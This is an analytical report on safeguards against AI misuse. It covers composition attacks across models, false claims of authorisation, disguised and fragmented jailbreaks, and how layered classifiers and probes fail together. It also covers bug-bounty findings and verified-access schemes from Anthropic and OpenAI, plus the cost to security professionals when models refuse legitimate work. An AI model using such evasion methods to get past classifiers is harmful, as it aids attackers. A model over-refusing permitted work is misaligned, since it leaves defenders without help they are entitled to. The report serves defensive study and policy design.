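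The parts can come from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refused malicious tasks with a weak model that complied but often lacked the skill. They used the strong model for the difficult, innocent part of a job and the weak one for the easy, malicious part. In 300 tests of writing working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, another weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

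The models are now old, and Jones and colleagues used another AI model to grade the code, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The reasoning behind the attack is less dated. Opus could not have stopped the attack by refusing every malicious request, because it received none. Its provider could search for patterns across one user's sessions, but could not see what the user did with a weak model on another computer.

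### The same words from different people

Combining answers takes some planning, but often a single request is enough, because the same words can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model never receives. To be certain of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails.

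Whether help is harmful often depends on facts outside the text, and the user decides which of those facts to reveal and can lie about them. A guardrail that has only the text must therefore treat an honest user and a careful liar alike. A more powerful filter would not solve this, because the request doesn't contain the missing information. Safety engineers in other fields already take context into account. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that self-driving cars are assessed for particular road layouts and speed limits, whereas work on frontier AI typically looks at the model apart from any specific use.

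Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Their essay originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether someone consented. They added that refusing all nudity is still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers.

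That concession narrows the argument considerably. A text-only guardrail can't separate good users from bad ones who send the same words, but turning both away may still be the right choice. Anthropic chose to do this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others elsewhere. Providers can also supply some of the missing context by checking who users are and what they are authorized to do.

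Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, as email scanners do. This is convincing for phishing. Their argument about biology has become less convincing, because it relied partly on the claim that the dangerous information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

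### Worst cases and ordinary costs

The obvious objection is that proving no guardrail can stop every attack doesn't show how much effort a typical attack takes. People still use locks even though a locksmith can open them, and cryptographers treat ciphers the same way. By the standard definition that Villa and colleagues give, a system is secure if every *efficient* attacker has a negligible advantage, which leaves open what someone with unlimited time could do. The filtering theorem itself uses a time-lock puzzle that anyone can solve with enough computation.

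This reply succeeds against the filtering theorem. The theorem applies to strong and weak guardrails alike and doesn't measure how hard any existing model is to attack. It therefore cannot explain why FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok 4.5 so easily but failed against Claude Fable 5, a difference that matters a great deal in practice. However, the comparison with ciphers is slightly too favorable to guardrails. Cryptographers can often tie a cipher's strength to a mathematical problem that experts have studied for decades, which gives them grounds for estimating the least work an attacker must do. Guardrail developers have no comparable basis for such an estimate.

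The reply is weaker against the composition and context arguments, because those attacks can take little effort. A false claim to own a website takes one sentence, and the automated question-splitting in the 2024 experiments typically took about six exchanges. A better classifier cannot make these attacks much harder without also turning away honest users who send the same words.

How hard it is to get past a guardrail therefore depends partly on how much legitimate work the developer is willing to block. In a narrow area of virology, where few people need help, the developer can refuse nearly everyone and make a successful attack difficult. Cybersecurity defenders need the same help as attackers every day, so attackers will probably still be able to get it easily with a plausible lie. This difference, along with the extra effort developers put into biology, may help explain why testers have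 found it better defended than other fields.

If a model gives useful help with dual-use work, its developer cannot trust a guardrail to stop every attacker. The composition and context arguments are enough to show this, even without the filtering theorem. The developer could escape them only by restricting the model to a small set of approved requests and answers, which, as Glukhov and colleagues note, would make it work like a large lookup table. The developer can still trust a guardrail to make an attack take more effort than success is worth to a particular attacker, but has to specify the attacker and the kind of help, and then measure the effort. The developer can also still trust a guardrail to hold long enough for someone to catch the attacker, since none of these proofs rules out detection over time. Composition makes this harder to justify, because each request may look harmless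 to a reviewer and some may have gone to another company's model.

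## How layers of guardrails work together, and where they fail together

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, compare the layers of defence in depth to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but if the holes are in different places, an attack that gets through one slice will probably hit the next. Adding more slices doesn't stop attacks that go through a hole they all share.

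### What each layer reads and what it misses

Refusal training alters the model itself. The model can use everything in the conversation to recognise a harmful request, including material it first has to decode or piece together. But developers also train the model to follow instructions, and many jailbreaks exploit this by telling it to play a role or stop refusing.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal training adds little protection against people who are trying to get past it. The paper tested different guardrails on a sample of prompts that attackers had written while testing an Anthropic model. With no refusal training, about 16% of the prompts got harmful answers. The figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded many requests so heavily that the meaning changed. Refusal training reduced it to about 14%, an input classifier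 to 2%, and an output classifier on top of that to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, since the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat it. Refusal training still stops people who ask bluntly and give up when refused.

An input classifier can stop an attack before the model writes any harmful text, but it has to predict from the request what the answer will contain. Attackers got around Anthropic's early classifiers by scattering the pieces of a request through harmless-looking material and having the model reassemble them.

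An output classifier can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), Sharma and colleagues' classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to detect harm early. An output classifier can also miss an answer that looks harmless without the request. In one test, attackers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". An exchange classifier catches many of these answers by checking them together with the request.

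Disguises like these can make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. They don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

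Classifiers that use the model's internal signals can be very simple. A linear probe takes the numbers the model computes for each token, multiplies each by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the totals over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged. For one model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

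A probe may miss an attack split into fragments, since each fragment can be harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

### Why different layers beat more layers

How well layered guardrails work depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer has three guardrails, any of which can block an attack alone, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, getting past one guardrail makes an attack no more likely to get past the others, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three.

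Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the guardrails, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can then reuse whatever worked.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a blind spot that all three guardrails share. Those attacks always get through. Each guardrail still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. Each misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks (0.05 ÷ 0.95), and if those misses are independent, almost none of the remaining attacks get past all three. About 5% of all attacks therefore get through, fifty times as many as before, and an attacker needs 14 independent attempts for a better than even chance of getting one through.

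Adding a fourth guardrail with the same blind spot would reduce the total miss rate from 5.01% to 5.00%. Adding one that worked differently, and missed half of all attacks whether or not the others caught them, would reduce it to 2.5%. In this example, a mediocre guardrail that fails independently helps more than any number of better ones that share the blind spot.

Most obviously, all these layers can miss a plausible lie, because they work only from the conversation. Layers trained on the same examples may also share blind spots. Ordinary engineering faults can do similar damage. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

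### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to build such layers. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each item. Software then produced many variations by translating and paraphrasing these examples and adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. It can cover a new kind of harm by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

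To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, though the paper claims only "over 3,000" hours because the estimate is so uncertain. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the better scores came from very long answers or from questions reworded to seem innocent, methods that exploited the grading more than the classifiers.

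Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of limited use to a novice, who needs reliable help with many steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting detailed help at each step of a ten-step process, they would get it at every step only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The researchers present this kind of calculation as an illustration, and it assumes independence, as the 0.1% figure above does. An attacker who finds one technique that works at every step, or who can retry failed steps, does much better.

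The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which made it impractical as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the thousands of hours of human attacks had been aimed at the prototype. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found four universal jailbreaks against a later, more practical pair of input and output classifiers, after 27 hours on average. Much of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so many requests.

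Cunningham and colleagues then tried three replacements, using eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted a technique as universal if it got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Real traffic refused |
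|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high. According to Anthropic's summary, the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

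The savings are large and clear. The evidence that the last system is harder to break than the first is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. A count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on who was looking. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the third system in the table, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

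The probe helps because it ranks exchanges differently from the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks through the probe and two separate classifiers of different sizes. The two classifiers tended to rank the same exchanges as most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This is direct evidence for choosing layers that differ. However, the attacks were fixed recordings, so nobody could search for prompts that fool both the probe and the classifier.

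Checking in two stages saves money, but the two stages do not count as separate layers in the arithmetic above. The second stage never sees an exchange that the first lets through, so an attacker who fools the first gets past both. If, hypothetically, the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the pair misses 11.8%, compared with 10% if everything went to the second. Developers can limit this loss by setting the first stage to flag exchanges on slight suspicion, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

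### Adding layers that differ

Based on FAR.AI's experience of attacking models, Timm and colleagues recommend internal probes, independent filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of a model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer. A jailbreak may cause the model to encode or translate its final answer, but the harmful content may still be in plain words in the notes, because the user's instructions about style don't necessarily apply there.

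They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot switch off a safety rule or assign the model a role that lacks one. Filters should take account of earlier turns in the conversation. Developers should test jailbreaks in combination, because they are often more effective together. They should also turn each new jailbreak into a template for later tests.

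The differences between companies fit this advice. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best-defended models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. But their tests don't measure each layer's contribution separately, so a developer with a limited budget can't use them to decide which layer to build first.

Anthropic has since added a layer that reviews conversations after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model rates the safety of its own conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two AI systems, so it doesn't account for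 attacks that both miss. Better evidence that the new layer fails differently from the others is that, since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

### Where to draw the blocking line

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. In a dual-use field, the developer must also decide which requests should be allowed and which should be blocked. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

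| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
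| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

The categories reflect whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Professional defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but Anthropic judges that these techniques are far more useful to attackers. The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on uplift. That makes sense as policy but is awkward to apply, because a flaw that other models struggle to find today may be easy to find once a competitor releases a better model.

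Anthropic also blocks many requests that it would prefer to allow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these a "safety margin" and says that Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. With this margin, a harmful request is still blocked if the classifier rates it as slightly less harmful than it is. The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a small bypass, which only unlocks requests within the margin, where most of the help is harmless or available elsewhere.

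Amazon researchers found a bypass of this kind in June 2026, which led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the margin worked as intended. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat.

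The margin widens the blocked area around requests that look suspicious, so it gives much less protection when an attack, such as a good lie, makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary. A universal jailbreak gets past the blocks on both the margin and the harmful core behind it. Widening the margin also flags more harmless requests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

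Anthropic changed which requests it allows again in September 2026, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that users may now search for flaws in source code, which people write and read, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run, because searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, so having it is rough evidence that a user is a defender, and it doesn't depend on the user's word. The evidence is only rough because anyone can download the source code of open-source programs.

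### What honest users lose

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, but they affected some professions far more than others. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complaining that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The security researcher Matt Suiche reported that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, even though Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use.

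An average over all traffic can hide this sort of concentration. The last system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 5 requests in 10,000. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 10,000 requests came from working chemists and that all the refusals fell on them. The system would then refuse a quarter of the chemists' requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably for chemistry questions. If a developer reports only an overall refusal rate, chemists and security engineers can't tell how often the system refuses requests like theirs.

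Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* allows a more direct estimate of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards apparently kept Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete, even though a fallback hands flagged cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

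Anthropic has reduced these interruptions since the launch, and says programmers using Fable 5.1 in Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer per session from the cyber safeguards than before. Part of that reduction comes from allowing searches for software flaws, so the figure reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If they are, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, which helps honest users without giving attackers more help.

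When security teams use AI to defend computer networks, a model's refusal can help an intruder. In *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, a Cisco Talos newsletter from August, Bianco (2026) explains that defenders normally have an advantage because they need to notice an intruder only once, at any step of the attack. Some teams now use AI agents to investigate alerts. If the model refuses partway through, the investigation slows or stops until a person takes over, and the intruder may use that time to finish the attack. Bianco adds that an intruder could disrupt an investigation deliberately, and argues that security teams should set their own guardrails and be able to suspend particular ones in authorised circumstances.

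Bianco gives no figures for how often this happens. Anthropic also lists malware analysis and incident response as benign uses, so a refusal there would be a classifier error, not a policy decision. Still, the imbalance in the complaint is real. A criminal who is refused can spend the evening trying other models, as the Telegram attacker did, but a company that has built its defences around one provider can't easily switch during an attack.

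Bianco's proposed remedy is harder to accept as it stands. If providers let every security team loosen its own guardrails, anyone claiming to be a security team could do the same, and criminals in Talos's own logs got help by making such claims. The plan can work only if providers can verify that an organisation is what it says it is.

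## How to control who gets which capabilities

A model can't verify a user's claim of permission, which is why simple lies worked for the criminals in Cisco Talos's logs. The check has to happen outside the conversation and use evidence that a liar would find hard to produce. Ordinary software then has to enforce the result, so that an unapproved user who types "I am authorised" gets no extra access.

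Verified access is the main way to control who can use a whole model. It also makes strict public guardrails easier to justify, because professionals whose work the public model blocks can seek verified access instead.

### From identity to revocation

A developer first verifies the applicant's identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals looser cyber safeguards. Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and business registration number. These checks are good evidence that the applicant exists, but they reveal little about the applicant's intentions because people who plan misuse can also have valid documents.

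The developer then needs evidence of the user's purpose. The programme's middle tier covers authorised break-ins. As evidence for this tier, a testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A company's own testing team needs proof of the company's security programme, plus staff certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

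Approval should unlock only the capabilities the work requires. Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with pathogens. Anthropic also advises approved companies to reserve the higher access tiers for the teams that need them, and to give no special access to employees who don't do security work.

Approved users still have to follow conditions. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps records to look for misuse. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards in place until an approved user or administrator switches to the looser ones. This should prevent some accidents, such as an AI agent taking on offensive work during a routine coding job, but it gives little protection against someone who has taken over the account and can make the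 same switch.

Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw access. Anthropic can narrow or end access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can withdraw a person's approval if they turn off the required account security, and they must then verify their identity again. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Developers should also recheck organisations on a fixed schedule, because a company can change owners or staff without telling anyone.

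Approving a person or an organisation doesn't show that they have permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic has in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is only a promise, which an approved tester could break.

### How the Anthropic and OpenAI schemes developed

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners it chose itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15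 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

On June 9 Anthropic released the successor model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. The account system therefore has to help keep the model's offensive skills away from the public. Such a system can enforce only distinctions that the provider can verify. When a US order that week barred foreign nationals from both models, Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

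In October Anthropic split its single-tier Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the most restricted one. Vetted organisations can now apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI started with a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). It later added stricter tiers for people willing to provide more proof. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and its tiers are Blue and Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* quotes OpenAI's figure of "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces". That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 200, because it includes Blue members, who get looser safeguards on general-purpose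 models but no specialised cyber models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification; account security rules |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Evidence of testing work; staff background checks; up to 75 users |
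| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity check and physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with some exceptions | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Separate approval with stronger verification |

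OpenAI also varies access by model. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they get the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red members can loosen those. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red membership and a further approval. This is sensible because an identity check that is adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

OpenAI warns Red members that it may still block some requests, so TechRadar goes too far in describing Red as having almost no safeguards. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI also tells applicants that its vetting checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The number of approved organisations doesn't show how many dishonest applicants got through.

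OpenAI vets institutions that want trusted access for biology research. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission, which a university virology department could show easily but a new consultancy with no laboratory would probably find harder. OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a separate scheme for approved business customers and, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic labs at US universities.

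Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and life sciences researchers can now apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2. Vetting institutions makes sense especially in biology because the dangerous work happens in a laboratory. A responsible institution controls who enters the lab and what they order, and those controls remain a safeguard even if the model helps a researcher too much.

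### Permissions inside a product

Many people use a model through another company's product. That company can't retrain the model, but it can control what the model is connected to and what reaches the user.

A builder can start by giving the model only the tools it needs, as Anthropic does with its scanning product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 scans the customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer can't prompt Mythos directly, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic reasons that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific outputs.

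This is a good argument, but those outputs can be dangerous too. A list of unrepaired flaws helps an attacker if other people also run the code. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account.

The model's credentials, the secrets that software presents to prove it has permission, should also be short-lived. An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it, so a thief might use a forgotten copy months later. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a replacement in which a company's own identity system verifies the identity of its software, and Anthropic then issues a temporary credential with limited permissions.

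Before any security scan, the builder should make the user prove that they control the target. Anthropic asks for similar proof when customers use its models through a cloud provider. The applicant links the cloud account by running a command that shows they are its administrator. Builders can ask for the same kind of proof for websites.

The builder should require human approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data. These requests should be infrequent, because a reviewer who gets fifty an hour will start approving them without reading them.

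Software outside the model has to enforce all of these limits. If the model is only instructed to scan approved sites, a jailbreak may override that instruction. A network rule that blocks every other site works regardless of what the model writes.

### Testing one website

Suppose a company sells a security-testing assistant, and a user asks it to look for weaknesses in an online shop at shop.example. A careful design might work like this:

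1. The product disregards any claim of ownership in the chat. It generates a long random code and asks the user to publish it in the domain's public records, which only someone who manages the domain can edit. The product then looks up the records itself. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites use the same technique.
2. The user names a manager who can authorise the test, and the product contacts that manager through the shop's published details. The manager approves a scope: this one site, for two hours on Tuesday, with no flooding and no changes to data.
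3. The product issues the assistant a credential that expires after two hours. All the assistant's traffic passes through a gateway that blocks every address outside the scope.
4. The assistant finds a form that seems to expose the customer database. It can confirm the flaw by asking the database for its version number. If a further test might alter records, the product blocks it until the manager has seen the exact action and agreed to change the scope.
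5. The product sends the findings to the manager and keeps a log of everything the assistant did.

Someone who lies about owning the shop doesn't get past the first step. A jailbreak might still get the assistant to attack another site, but the gateway would block the traffic.

The second step is necessary because someone can control a domain without having the authority to test it. A junior employee may manage the domain records without having permission to attack the shop. The shop may send customers to a payment company's servers, which the shop's manager has no right to include in the scope. A criminal who had hijacked the domain could pass the first check, so the product has to contact the manager through details it found independently. Even those details could be false if the criminal controls the website.

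The gateway also can't stop a user from reusing what the assistant writes. If the report contains working attack code, the user can run it against a different shop from another computer. The report should therefore describe the flaw and how to fix it, but leave out the attack code unless the user has passed a stricter check.

Large firms already offer a version of this with more human involvement. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners, including Accenture and Cisco, that use its cyber models to help protect their customers. Safeguards can include a defined scope, logging and human oversight, and the customers get no direct access to the model.

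### Stolen accounts, front companies, insiders and resellers

Verified access gives criminals a reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic makes API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and will stop accepting API keys for that tier on December 15, 2026. That change is worthwhile because an attacker with an AI agent can do a lot in a week. These measures do much less against malicious software on a computer where the user has already signed in.

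Front companies are harder to stop. If a small testing firm lacks stronger credentials, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A criminal would need time and money to fake all that, but a state could prepare a year ahead or buy a real firm.

Some of the evidence is also a better sign of skill than of honesty. A recent CVE credit can meet the evidence requirement for a security firm, and a talented criminal could earn one. Anthropic says that meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee approval. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to provide access. Both are sensible questions to ask about a firm that a hostile state could control.

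An insider at a genuine company can pass every identity check, but limiting the number of approved users reduces this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 7% with 75 users (1 − 0.999⁷⁵) and about 2.5% with 25.

OpenAI's biology terms also call for customers to name a person responsible for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. But a customer has to discover the misuse first, and it may be reluctant to report itself if it expects to lose access. The developer therefore needs its own ways of detecting misuse.

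Resellers could defeat the scheme by passing one verified account's capabilities on to strangers. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval prohibits resale and any other access for outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service offered to customers. It accepts services in which the approved firm's own staff operate the model and review the results, and some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. This is the right limit, because those customers could direct the model without being vetted.

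A ban on resale is hard to enforce, however, because an account that secretly serves strangers may look like one used by a busy security team. Account fraud is also well organised. Anthropic reports that people copying its models' capabilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make each fake account more expensive, but an attacker who wants help with a single break-in needs only one account.

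### Privacy, exclusion and the power to decide

Verified access reduces users' privacy. Applicants hand over identity documents, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. A security researcher's prompts may describe unpatched flaws, so a leak could help attackers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks could also drive users elsewhere.

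Most people don't need verified access, since the public models still handle everyday secure programming. For companies worried about data retention, Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer does any human review. This is reassuring for an honest bank, but a malicious customer would be reviewing its own conduct. Anthropic should therefore offer these safeguards only to organisations it has checked thoroughly.

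The schemes also exclude some legitimate researchers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. Even eligible people may have trouble getting verified. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described security researcher reported that Anthropic's program had verified them instantly, but OpenAI's kept rejecting them and its support staff said they could do nothing. This is one unconfirmed account, but OpenAI's help page says that support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

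Developers can reply that the lower tiers cover most defensive work, and that an organisation without access can hire an approved partner. That is a good answer for a small company that wants its network tested, but a poor one for an independent researcher whose job is to discover new kinds of attack. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps people who can find better evidence. Both companies could also let applicants appeal to a person with the power to reverse a mistake, without lowering the standard for admission.

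The last objection is about the power of AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. They also sell security products, so commercial interests could influence whom they admit. Their policies differ. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, while Daybreak's users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. Either choice is defensible, but outsiders have little say in it.

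Someone has to decide, though, and giving the least restricted models to everyone or to no one would probably be worse for defenders. The objection is strongest where nobody outside the company can check its decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, Anthropic's was the highest at 34%, and the policies largely lacked independent oversight. The study covered written commitments on catastrophic risk in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies choose who gets access.

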